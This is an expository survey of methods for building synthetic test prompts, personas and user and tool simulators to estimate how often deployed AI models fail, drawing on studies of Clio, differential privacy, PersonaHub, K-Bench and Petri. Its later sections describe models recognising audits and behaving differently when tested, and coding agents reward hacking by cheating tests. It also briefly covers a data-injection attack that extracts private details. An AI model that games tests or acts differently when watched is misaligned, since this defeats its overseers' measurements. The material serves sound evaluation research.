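The quota is the number of prompts the generator writes for each cluster. With proportional quotas, a cluster that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic gets 10 of 10,000 prompts. The failure rate across the whole set then estimates the overall rate, but the evaluator learns little about the small cluster, because ten prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent. Flattened quotas give each cluster the same number of prompts. This tests the small clusters better, and the evaluator can still estimate the overall rate by averaging the clusters' failure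 rates, weighted by traffic share.

Proportional quotas work well if the groups are of similar size. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a set of synthetic support chats divided among service groups in the same proportions as a company's 148,000 real support concerns. The six named groups each account for 12.7 to 18 percent, so each received roughly 1,300 to 1,800 chats. The remaining 680 went to "Others", where a rare kind of problem would have no recorded share of its own. The synthetic clusters were about as compact and well separated as the real ones, but this is weak evidence of realism because chats with the wrong details could form equally neat clusters.

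RouteNator mixes the two approaches. Belavadi and colleagues say their data match real-world distributions, but they also present a roughly even spread across templates, images, videos and backgrounds as an advantage. An even spread makes sense for training, where a model needs examples of uncommon requests. To estimate a failure rate from the same data, a researcher would first have to reweight the content types by their shares of real traffic.

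Generators repeat themselves, so evaluators compare each new prompt with earlier ones and discard near-copies. This can distort the mix of clusters because those with little variety lose the most prompts, so evaluators need to replace each discarded prompt with another from the same cluster. Real users also repeat themselves. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using an identical prompt structure for sexual role-play. Evaluators should count such repeated prompts in the traffic share even if they test the wording only once.

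Further filters remove prompts that are off topic or implausible. RouteNator rejects queries that use unrealistic language or exceed its length limits. A filter for unrealistic language can easily select for good prose instead of realism, and it might well reject the real question about "gpu consume". A safer filter runs each generated prompt back through the clustering pipeline and checks that it is assigned to the cluster it was generated from, although this confirms only the topic.

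Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it identified the right one of 20 broad categories 94 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 84 percent for concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute part of the drop to poorer synthetic data, because the model writing it was evasive about such topics. A cluster of dangerous requests can therefore have as many prompts as planned but contain mostly mild ones, which would probably make the target model look safer than it is.

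### Privacy and small groups

Clio discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts, because a description of a small group could identify its members. If the minimum is 1,000 conversations in a sample of one million, at most 1,000 clusters can remain. A kind of request that makes up less than 0.1 percent of the sample is either discarded or grouped into a larger cluster, whose summary is unlikely to mention it.

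Groups of this size are large enough to matter. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, a group with 0.05 percent of traffic accounts for 25,000 of them. If the target model fails on one in 5,000 of those conversations, it fails five times a day in this group alone, an overall rate of one in 10 million. Together, a hundred groups of 500 conversations each would make up 5 percent of the sample. Evaluators who discard small groups should at least record their total share and report it as untested. The discarded traffic could add anything from zero to that full share to the overall failure rate.

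Researchers also set minimum group sizes for other kinds of synthetic data. In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) built artificial viewing histories for a short-video platform by pooling groups of at least ten real users who shared the same ten clusters of interests. This excluded users with unusual combinations of interests, and the procedure also filtered out users with little activity. The synthetic histories preserved the relative frequency of actions such as likes and skips, but comparing those frequencies cannot show which kinds of users are missing.

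Minimum cluster sizes and instructions to omit names don't guarantee privacy. Using a local copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker who adds conversations to the data can extract private details despite all of Clio's layers of protection. They also report that Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, opened it to outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot and published cluster summaries from it. An outside privacy audit failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider attackers who add conversations. Auditors without access to logs could use published summaries as seeds for prompts, but only for clusters that pass the privacy filters.

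A formal guarantee is available from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a procedure releases. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one added or removed record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set E of possible outputs,

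Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11. For five conversations the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the released data must look much the same whether or not five people wrote about a certain problem. For a thousand conversations the limit is e^100, which is no real constraint. The definition therefore requires hiding only very small groups, but the noise a working system adds can hide much larger ones.

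Liu and colleagues measured this loss with a private pipeline modeled on Clio. It adds noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords from which a model writes each summary. They ran it on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its summaries with those of an ordinary pipeline. As they lowered ε for the clustering step from 10 to 8, 4 and 2, the share of the ordinary pipeline's topics that it covered fell from 0.723 to 0.461, 0.271 and 0.078. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Since the ordinary pipeline aimed for an average of about 150 conversations per cluster, the noise removed far larger groups than the definition alone would seem to require. Liu and colleagues name their private clustering algorithm as a main cause, and a better algorithm might lose less.

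The first reduction in ε removed 11 percent of the summaries but 36 percent of the topic coverage, so the researchers suspected that the algorithm systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. They could not determine which topics disappeared. Someone reading only the surviving summaries would not notice the loss. A judge model preferred the private summaries to the ordinary ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, even at the setting where most topics had disappeared.

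A developer could instead generate the prompts themselves under differential privacy. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) names two main methods. In private fine-tuning, the developer trains a language model on the real texts while limiting each text's influence and adding noise, then samples from the model. In private evolution, the developer generates candidate texts with an existing model and uses noisy feedback from the private data to choose which to keep and refine. Both methods work less well for rare situations, because few real texts contribute to training on them or support candidates that resemble them.

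The noise also protects unusual people less well than others. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given record was in the data behind a synthetic release. Across four datasets and three kinds of generator, differential privacy reduced average leakage considerably, but reduced it less for atypical records than for random ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40 percent of the remaining leakage. The audit did not measure how well the synthetic text represents rare groups. Together with the losses in Urania, though, it suggests that stronger noise could deprive evaluators of much of the tail while leaving the people in it more exposed than average.

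A developer can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the small clusters in-house. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a few authorized staff. Evaluators could generate prompts under similar restrictions and publish only the traffic shares and failure rates, but outsiders could not then inspect the prompts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare behaviors, because it finds only patterns that many conversations share. A request that occurs once in 5 million conversations has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so to test it the evaluator needs a seed that doesn't come from real traffic.

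## Writing prompts from personas

A persona can serve as a seed when the logs contain no example of a situation. The evaluator describes an imagined user to the generator and asks what that person would type. In one example from *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), the persona is a moving company driver, and the generator writes a request for step-by-step instructions on getting a grand piano out of a third-floor apartment. For a musician, it writes a question about audio filters.

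Evaluators don't need real traffic to write prompts from personas, so they can generate requests that no user has sent yet. But they also choose how many prompts to generate for each persona. Unlike the size of a cluster of real requests, the number of prompts written for a nurse doesn't indicate how common such requests are.

### Where the personas come from

Ge and colleagues built their collection, PersonaHub, to produce varied training data, not tests. They showed a language model pages from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children, for instance, yielded a pediatric nurse. Some people leave little trace online, so they also asked the model who was close to each persona, which led from the nurse to a chronically ill child. They repeated this step six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523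 personas.

PersonaHub's personas equal about 13 percent of the world's population in number, but they are not a sample of it. The number of personas of a given kind depends on how much web text suggests them, and removing duplicates discards most of what repetition might have shown about how common that kind of person is. PersonaHub is therefore useful for finding situations to test, but not for weighting them by how often they occur.

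NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) instead uses US census data to match the real population. The American set has since grown to 6 million personas with more than 560 occupations, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA*. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes the whole collection, about 53 million personas from seven countries, and how the company makes them. A program first draws scores for five personality traits. A statistical model trained on census tables and similar records then draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location together, which avoids impossible combinations such as a three-year-old surgeon. Next, a language model adds a cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies. Finally, a language model turns all this into nine descriptions, one of which covers the person's health conditions and behavior as a patient.

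The census supports only the demographic part of a persona. If an evaluator uses the health descriptions to write medical questions, the mix of illnesses comes from the language model. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes the same division between census-based demographics and model-written detail. Better data for that detail may be hard to find. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that existing large datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct realistic, integrated personas.

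### Evolving a program that writes personas

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give another reason not to match the population. A population with realistic proportions contains few of the unusual users who, they argue, cause the critical failures in stress tests. They aimed instead for support coverage, meaning that the personas should span the whole range of human traits and opinions even if this over-represents the extremes.

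The researchers optimized the program that writes the personas rather than the personas. The program takes a description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and usually two or three dimensions on which the people should differ. It places each person on these dimensions, then uses a language model to expand each placement into a full persona. To score a version of the program, the researchers had 25 of its personas answer a questionnaire and averaged each persona's answers on each dimension, which gave a point for each persona. They used six measures of how well the points filled the space, such as the size of the largest empty region. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the code, kept the best-scoring versions and repeated this 500 times.

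Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. In the table, KL divergence measures how much the density of the personas differs from that of the humans, and is zero for a perfect match.

| Source of personas | Within human bounds | Human distribution covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
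| Evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Invented life histories (Concordia) | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| A name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program had the best density match, although the search had rewarded only spread. This is plausible because ordinary methods produce personas that bunch around agreeable, stereotyped answers, so spreading them out also makes them more like people. However, even the best program missed more than a third of the human distribution. The search never used the human answers, but the test was not entirely new to the program, because the Big Five Inventory was one of four examples that Gemini followed when it wrote the training questionnaires. The human answers also came from online personality tests, whose takers are not a random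 sample of any AI system's users.

Test prompts are free text, so questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence about them. Paglieri and colleagues had personas respond to a car crash in which a distracted driver had hit them. Personas from the baselines stayed polite and cooperative with the driver, while some from the evolved programs became openly frustrated. An evaluator would want the frustrated personas, since a desperate or angry user may write things that a polite one would not. But this evidence is mostly qualitative, and the researchers consider current measures of diversity in free text very noisy.

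### More detail can mean less variety

One way to get more varied prompts is to add detail to the personas. *DeepPersona* (2025) calls existing personas shallow and reports that its own descriptions cover far more attributes than PersonaHub's and score much higher on uniqueness. Both gains are in the descriptions themselves, and a model may still respond to very different descriptions in much the same way.

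Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by adding attributes to personas one at a time. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. At each level, a model took on each persona in turn and answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes. The researchers averaged the model's internal representations of the answers into one vector per persona and measured the mean distance between all pairs of vectors.

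Personas moved closer together as they became more detailed, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call persona manifold collapse. For one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean distance fell from 14.38 with age and gender alone to 7.55, 6.33 and finally 5.90. The total drop across six models ranged from 23 to 59 percent, and was larger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. On the same Qwen model, personas from PersonaHub had a mean distance of 6.84 and those from Nemotron-Personas 5.25, both less than half of 14.38.

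Longer prompts do not seem to be the cause, because the distances showed no steady decline when the researchers kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the description from 12 tokens (word fragments) to more than 2,000. Rewording also made little difference, so they conclude that the attributes interfere with one another inside the model. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the paper gives 5.90 for the fourth level of the same Qwen model in its main results but 9.79 in a figure caption.

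The study also found that simple personas predicted behavior better. Simulated customers given only an age and gender were right 70 percent of the time about whether a marketing email would get many clicks, compared with 58.6 percent for those given detailed customer profiles. This comparison isolates the effect of detail less well, because a profile of a brand's ideal customer describes a narrow group by design.

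Neither experiment had personas write test prompts. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) comes closer by measuring variety in text written from personas. It compares detailed PersonaHub descriptions with versions cut to their first clause, such as "a PR manager", on 100 creative-writing tasks. According to a later summary in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026), the detail added little variety of wording beyond the effect of a longer prompt.

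Evaluators should therefore probably limit a persona to the few attributes that might affect the failure, and measure variety in the prompts rather than in the personas. The usual attributes may not be the right ones. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) reviewed 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles and found demographics in nearly all the resulting personas. For a failure involving medication, whether the user has already taken the pills may matter more than demographics.

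### Persona prompts next to real queries

Ventirozos and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of persona-based writing with real traffic. They worked with Autotrader UK, a car marketplace that wanted a small parser model to turn typed queries into search filters. Each synthetic query started from a structured request, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit. Six language models wrote 118,098 queries using nine prompts. Each model received the same requests under all nine prompts, so differences in the resulting queries between prompts are not due to the requests.

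One prompt gave only the request. Seven others added every combination of personality cues, suggested adjectives and an instruction about syntax. The ninth described a resident of a British postcode area. The researchers compared the generated queries with 1,214 queries written by nine recruited annotators and 15,304 queries from a month of live traffic. They converted the queries into embeddings, fitted a simple distribution to each set, and computed a symmetric version of KL divergence between the two fits. Lower values in the second column mean the queries were closer to live traffic.

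| Added to the request | Distance from live traffic | Mean words | Unfaithful share of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, adjectives, syntax | 812.5 | 17.3 | 42% |
| Personality, syntax | 821.6 | 17.1 | 42% |
| Adjectives, syntax | 830.9 | 15.7 | 40% |
| Syntax | 841.5 | 15.7 | 38% |
| Demographics | 894.1 | 18.9 | 37% |
| Nothing | 902.2 | 15.3 | 32% |
| Personality | 927.1 | 20.8 | 28% |
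| Personality, adjectives | 928.7 | 21.5 | 37% |
| Adjectives | 945.0 | 16.5 | 33% |

The four prompts with a syntax instruction produced the queries closest to real traffic. The instruction told the generator to use one of six forms, such as a noun phrase or bare keywords, and gave two examples. The forms appeared at frequencies taken from an older study of web searches. This worked because people searching for a car typically type phrases like "BMW 330i" and "wheelchair accessible" instead of full sentences. Function words such as articles and prepositions made up 20.8 percent of the words in live traffic but 42.3 percent in the annotators' queries, and the syntax instruction removed some of them.

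Personality cues added politeness, hesitation and first-person phrasing, and made queries 3.4 words longer on average. Used alone, they made queries less like live traffic, but combined with the other additions they made queries slightly more like it. Their main benefit was for training. Parsers trained on queries with personality cues scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher out of 100 on the annotators' queries, probably because the training data worded the same request in more ways. Across the nine prompts, closeness to live traffic was only weakly related to parser scores, so a prompt that produces good training data may still produce unrealistic tests.

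The queries from all nine prompts were still very different from real ones. Live queries averaged 4.8 words, and 47.3 percent had at most two words, compared with 0.9 percent of synthetic queries. Style explains only part of this difference. On the fields that both sets could contain, the structured requests averaged 5.1 constraints and live queries 2.4. A generator that has to express five constraints cannot write a query as short as "BMW 330i". The annotators' queries were also long, averaging 14.3 words, so hiring people to write test inputs would not have brought them down to the length of live queries.

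Search boxes invite shorter text than chatbots do, but Autotrader is not the only case where synthetic queries had unrealistic lengths. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares three synthetic sets with 1,000 real Danish queries to a document-search assistant. The set written as keywords averaged 6.5 words per query, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2 percent of its queries were single words, compared with 8.8 percent of the real ones. Adobe's synthetic search queries also had a realistic typical length but included none of the longest queries.

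### Defects in the written queries

To find faulty queries, Ventirozos and colleagues took a mixed pool of 9,000 and selected the 927 that every parser got wrong in every training run. Three judge models compared each query with its original request, and a majority labeled 345 (37 percent) unfaithful. The researcher who checked 100 cases by hand was less strict and overturned 16 of the judges' 40 "unfaithful" labels. The 37 percent rate applies only to these hard cases, not to the synthetic queries as a whole.

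The most common defect was a missing constraint, which the judges mentioned in 57 percent of their verdicts of "unfaithful". The syntax instruction seems partly responsible, since words such as "under" and "within" look like dispensable grammar but express a price or distance limit. Other queries reversed a limit, turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". The demographic prompt caused a separate error, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the persona's town and taste for bargains into the query, so that a request with no location or price became a search for the "cheapest Volvo XC40" near Doncaster.

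Real users also leave out such words, and 83 percent of the live queries contained none, so an incomplete query may be perfectly realistic. For failure testing, however, evaluators need to grade and classify the prompt as written rather than by its seed. If the seed describes a user who has taken an overdose but the prompt never mentions it, an ordinary answer is not a failure, and the result does not belong in the overdose category.

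The defects also varied with the generator. The judges found none among Qwen3's 78 hard cases but 63 among Hunyuan-A13B's 101, although the two models were given different requests. Only 6 of the 27 articles in the review by Salminen and colleagues used more than one model, so for many persona recipes there is little evidence that they transfer to other models.

### From a population to its requests

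Even a perfect set of personas would not give the deployment distribution. Suppose people fall into groups h. Let πₕ be each group's share of the population, uₕ the average number of conversations a member has with the product (zero for people who never use it), and qₕ(x) the share of those conversations that consist of input x. Then

P(x) = Σₕ πₕ uₕ qₕ(x) / Σₕ πₕ uₕ

A census gives each group's share of the population, πₕ, but not how much the group uses the product, uₕ, or what it asks, qₕ. An evaluator who writes the same number of prompts for each persona assumes that everyone uses the product equally and lets the generator decide what they ask.

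Suppose nurses are 1 percent of the population, use a chatbot ten times as often as other people, and ask about medication doses in 2 percent of their conversations. Everyone else does so in 0.1 percent. The true share of dose questions is

(0.01 × 10 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.27 percent

Assuming equal use lowers this to 0.12 percent. A generator may also exaggerate how often people ask about their jobs. In the examples from Ge and colleagues, the driver asks about moving furniture and the musician about sound, although real drivers and musicians also want help with emails. If the generator makes half of the nurses' prompts dose questions, the estimate under equal use rises to 0.60 percent. These two errors could cancel, so a correct estimate would not show that either assumption was correct.

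NVIDIA claims that conditioning each query on a demographically grounded persona forces the generator to span "the actual population it'll be deployed against". At best this is true of the people, not of the queries they would send, and a product's users may be very unrepresentative of the census population. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that neither PersonaHub nor Nemotron-Personas-USA stores any search queries for its personas. It describes a corpus of about a million personas with roughly five queries each, but these are also synthetic, and a list of queries doesn't show how often anyone would send them.

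The Autotrader results are consistent with this, since the demographic prompt ranked only fifth of nine in closeness to live traffic. However, they are not a strong test of census-based personas, because Ventirozos and colleagues did not preserve the real combinations of attributes. They chose among 111 postcode areas with equal probability and then picked attributes at random from each area's list.

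Paglieri and colleagues suggest that once personas cover the full range, an evaluator can resample them to match any target density. This works for traits, where surveys provide the target. For requests, the target is the deployment distribution, which the evaluator would need logs or assumptions to estimate. A persona also doesn't specify the occasion for a request. The same person may ask for a recipe at noon and for help with a panic attack at three in the morning, and the evaluator could not learn how often each happens by changing the mix of personas.

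### When personas are the better seed

Personas are most useful when there is no usage data to cluster, such as before a launch or before a product supports a new language. Records of the people who will have access are then a better starting point than a census. A hospital planning a chatbot for discharged patients knows their ages, languages and diagnoses. It can write personas from these records and add an occasion to each, such as a missed dose. It can also model the form of the messages on those sent to a similar service, much as the syntax instruction was modeled on web searches.

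The hospital still doesn't know who will write, or how often, so it should report a range. If the chatbot fails in one in 1,000 conversations about missed doses and one in 100,000 other conversations, and missed doses make up between 1 and 5 percent of conversations, the overall failure rate is between about 2 and 6 per 100,000. Running more prompts would not narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing how often people will ask about missed doses.

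Where real traffic exists, evaluators can combine personas with clusters. The cluster fixes the topic and its share of traffic, and the persona varies only who is asking. For a cluster of multiple-choice history questions, the generator might write as a student taking an online quiz, a teacher preparing a test or someone running a pub quiz. Evaluators should base length and spelling on real messages in the cluster, and check for and remove details that leak in from the persona.

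The mix of personas within a cluster remains an assumption, but evaluators can check whether it matters by scoring each kind of persona separately. If the target model invents missing answer options for 1 percent of the students and 1.2 percent of the teachers, any mix of the two gives nearly the same cluster rate. If the figures are 1 and 10 percent, the cluster rate could be anywhere in between, and the evaluator has to search the logs for signs of who is asking.

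## Simulating users and agent environments over many turns

A single prompt tests only one response, but some failures develop over many turns. A chatbot may gradually come to endorse a user's delusion, or an agent may work for hours before it deletes the wrong folder. To test for these failures, evaluators need something that responds to the target model after every turn. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user, and a tool simulator is one that invents the results of an agent's tool calls, such as the contents of a file or an error message.

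Each simulated answer becomes part of the target model's next input, so errors accumulate. Write hₜ for the conversation before the user's t-th message uₜ, P(uₜ | hₜ) for the probability that a real user would write that message at that point, and S(uₜ | hₜ) for the simulator's probability. The importance weight of a conversation with T user messages is then

∏ₜ P(uₜ | hₜ) / S(uₜ | hₜ)

The target model's responses cancel in this ratio because the same model writes them in both cases. Nobody can compute the weight, since P is unknown, but the formula shows how small errors compound over turns. If a simulator is 10 percent more likely than it should be at each turn to write the message that leads towards a failure, it produces a path of 20 such messages 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times too often.

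### Two ways to simulate a user

In a goal-conditioned simulator, the evaluator gives the simulator a goal, such as getting a refund for shoes in the wrong size, and the facts the user knows, such as the order number. The evaluator may add a persona and rules about what to withhold at first. At each turn, the simulator reads the conversation and writes the next user message, until it reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of turns. The goal keeps the conversation on the situation being tested and lets a grader check whether the agent did what the user wanted.

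The simplest way to build such a simulator is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as the user. But developers train assistant models to write clear, complete and cooperative text, and the models can keep writing this way when they play a user. The simulated customer may give the order number before the agent asks, answer every question in full and stay polite through five failed attempts. The agent would then probably look more reliable than it is with customers who type only "doesnt work".

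The alternative is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Ordinary chat training teaches a model to predict the assistant's next message. Microsoft's UserLM-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, was instead trained on WildChat conversations to predict what the user writes, given a short statement of the user's intent and the conversation so far. Real conversations include vague openings, changes of mind and the points at which people stopped writing.

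Estimated failure rates can depend heavily on when simulated users end the conversation. If real users abandon a conversation with probability 0.1 after each reply, only 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent, write a twentieth message. A simulator that always continues would overstate the rate of a failure that occurs only at that point by a factor of about 7.

A simulator trained on real turns imitates the people in its data, here WildChat's users from 2023 and 2024, and that data contains few examples of any rare situation. If an evaluator needs a simulated user who hides an overdose until the eighth message, a large assistant model will probably follow that instruction more reliably than a small model trained on everyday chats. A reasonable compromise is to use the assistant model to choose what the user reveals and the trained model to word it, although the two models may not work well together.

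Evaluators can check any simulator directly by having real people and simulated users attempt the same tasks with the same agent. They need to compare results task by task, because the agent could have the same success rate in both groups but fail on different tasks. They also need to read the failed conversations, since a simulator that stops pursuing its goal or makes up an order number can cause a failure that the grader attributes to the agent.

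### Simulated patients in K-Bench

User simulators suit mental health testing because people often disclose a risk gradually, and evaluators cannot put real patients in danger to test a chatbot. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels et al., 2026) tested 125 model configurations on 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. The patients vary along 122 variables, including their history, their coherence and how readily they disclose information. Of the 200 patients, 160 face at least one active risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o plays every patient from a prompt.

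Unusually, Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real people. They took 50 voice conversations between users and an AI system called Amanda, containing 1,151 user turns, and cut both the real and the simulated text into passages of about 20 words. They converted the passages to embeddings and measured the distance between the two sets. The distances were similar for all four models playing the patient, and plots of the embeddings showed substantial overlap with the real users. They chose GPT-4o because it was about as realistic as the others and cheaper.

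The original studies had not let users at risk continue, so all 50 real conversations are free of risk, and the researchers compared them only with simulated patients who were also free of risk. They have not tested whether the 160 simulated patients at risk behave like real people in danger. Short passages also capture wording better than timing. For example, a simulated patient who admits to suicidal plans on the third turn may use much the same phrases as a real one who denies them until the fifteenth.

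Timing could affect the results, because configurations differed most on risk exploration, which measures whether the model asks about the danger. Scores on it ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100. Asking helps more with a simulated patient who answers every direct question honestly than it would with a guarded person. Average overall scores were nearly the same for low-severity cases (96.81) and cases of imminent danger (96.38). The models may cope that well, but the simulated patients may also make severe danger easy to recognize.

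Vowels and colleagues also found that when several risks emerged, some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or a referral. They marked those items as not applicable, which avoids penalizing the model for the cutoff but leaves its later behavior untested. K-Bench's results would need reweighting to estimate a failure rate in deployment, because far fewer than 80 percent of a chatbot's users are likely to be at risk.

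### Realistic tasks and realistic environments

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes task realism (whether anyone would make such a request) from environment realism (whether the files, tools and errors look real). An agent's test can look artificial if either is missing. A request to fix a failing test is an ordinary task, but it will look staged if the project has only three files and every command works the first time. A copy of a real codebase will also look staged if a colleague's email about shutting down the agent happens to be open in it.

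To measure only how realistic the environment is, the British institute's researchers had a model re-create a real, harmless session. Because the task is genuine, any remaining suspicion of being tested must come from the simulated surroundings. They also built a scaffold that gives the target model a system prompt (its standing instructions) and tools closer to those of a real coding product. On tasks that tested whether models would sabotage research, target models mentioned being tested less often with this scaffold than with the original version of Petri, Anthropic's audit tool.

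That comparison is limited because the model running the audit could go back and try another branch of the conversation, and the researchers scored the last branch. They acknowledge that the auditor may sometimes have stopped at a branch where the target was suspicious but the auditor didn't notice. Retrying also makes it harder to estimate a failure rate, because which branches are kept depends on how the target model behaved.

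Suspicion can also distort results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. A model that thinks a website is fake may take an action there that it would avoid on the real site, in which case the test overstates the failure rate. A model that recognizes a test of its alignment may behave better than usual, in which case the test understates it. For most of the models studied, the reasoning in a majority of samples mentioned the possibility that services such as GitHub were simulated. This count includes samples where the model raised the possibility without settling on it, so it does not show how often models acted on the belief.

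### Inventing tool results

An agent's session may involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, databases and websites outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't be given access to live systems, and restoring them all to their state during the original session is often impossible, so Williams and colleagues built a tool simulator for replaying agent sessions. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, drawn uniformly from those for which they still had the complete state of the code.

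The simulator is GPT-5.4 with four aids.

| Aid | How it helps | Where it helps less |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | The simulator can repeat a recorded result when the new model makes the same call, and adapt it when the call is similar | When the new model takes a different path |
| The codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The simulator can run commands and return what actually happens | Commands that need the network or other outside systems |
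| A database of past tool calls and their results | The simulator can see what results of this kind look like | Facts specific to this session |
| Read-only access to online services | The simulator can look up what a request would have returned | Requests that change something |

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4, acting as judge, the beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent with all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Every aid they tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up. The team had alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the final judge was harder to fool than the first.

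Even so, 49.5 percent means only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, and GPT-5.4 may share blind spots with a simulator built on the same model. A simulated tool result can also be convincing but wrong in a way that changes whether the agent fails. For example, if a file was missing in the real session but the simulator invents reasonable contents for it, the transcript looks normal but the agent never meets the error. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so a simulator whose tools fail too rarely would lower the measured rate of misaligned behavior without looking any less realistic. The original session helps because it records the tool failures that occurred.

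Comparing failure rates is therefore a better test than asking a judge. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions with simulated tools, the model misbehaved about as often in each category as it had in the real sessions. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from the easiest case. A model replayed on its own sessions should often repeat its earlier calls, so the recorded results remain useful. A new model that behaves differently will diverge from the recorded sessions sooner, and the simulator will have to invent more tool results.

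### The realism win rate

In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model simulates both the user and the tools, rather than starting from a recorded session. It reads a seed instruction, such as one to test whether the target model will help conceal fraud, and then writes everything the target sees, including the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

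Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure called the realism win rate to study how easily a model can tell these audits from real use. A judge sees one synthetic and one real transcript and ranks them by realism. With m synthetic transcripts sᵢ and n real ones rⱼ, the measure is

realism win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge ranks sᵢ above rⱼ) / (m · n)

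A rate of 50 percent means the judge chooses the synthetic transcript as often as the real one, and a rate near zero means it almost always identifies the synthetic one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the target model as the judge. They argue that counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound on its awareness, while asking it directly to tell test from deployment probably comes closer to an upper bound.

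The win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. In one of their experiments, ordinary Petri audits of Claude Haiku 4.5 won 66 percent of comparisons with Haiku as judge, whereas audits of the more capable Opus 4.7 won 3 percent with Opus 4.7 as judge. Haiku's figure reflects its poor ability to tell audits from real transcripts, not audits that were more realistic than the real thing. Judges can also be inconsistent. They found cases where one transcript beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first.

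Win rates also depend on the choice of real transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each audit with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 coding sessions from AI safety researchers. An audit about a corrupt employer may lose to a chat about recipes because of its subject, however well the auditor model simulated the office. OpenAI's comparison removed this difference by giving both versions the same beginning, so its 49.5 percent cannot be compared with Petri's win rates.

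### Making Petri audits harder to recognize

Petri's second version added a realism filter, which scores each action of the auditor model against written instructions and asks for a revision if the score is too low. Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, where a coding agent cheats to satisfy a test instead of doing the task, this raised the average win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge did not recognize the audit, from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, perhaps because artificial surroundings had little effect on it. But the judge still recognized the audits in two thirds of comparisons, so the result doesn't show how often agents would hack in a fully convincing environment.

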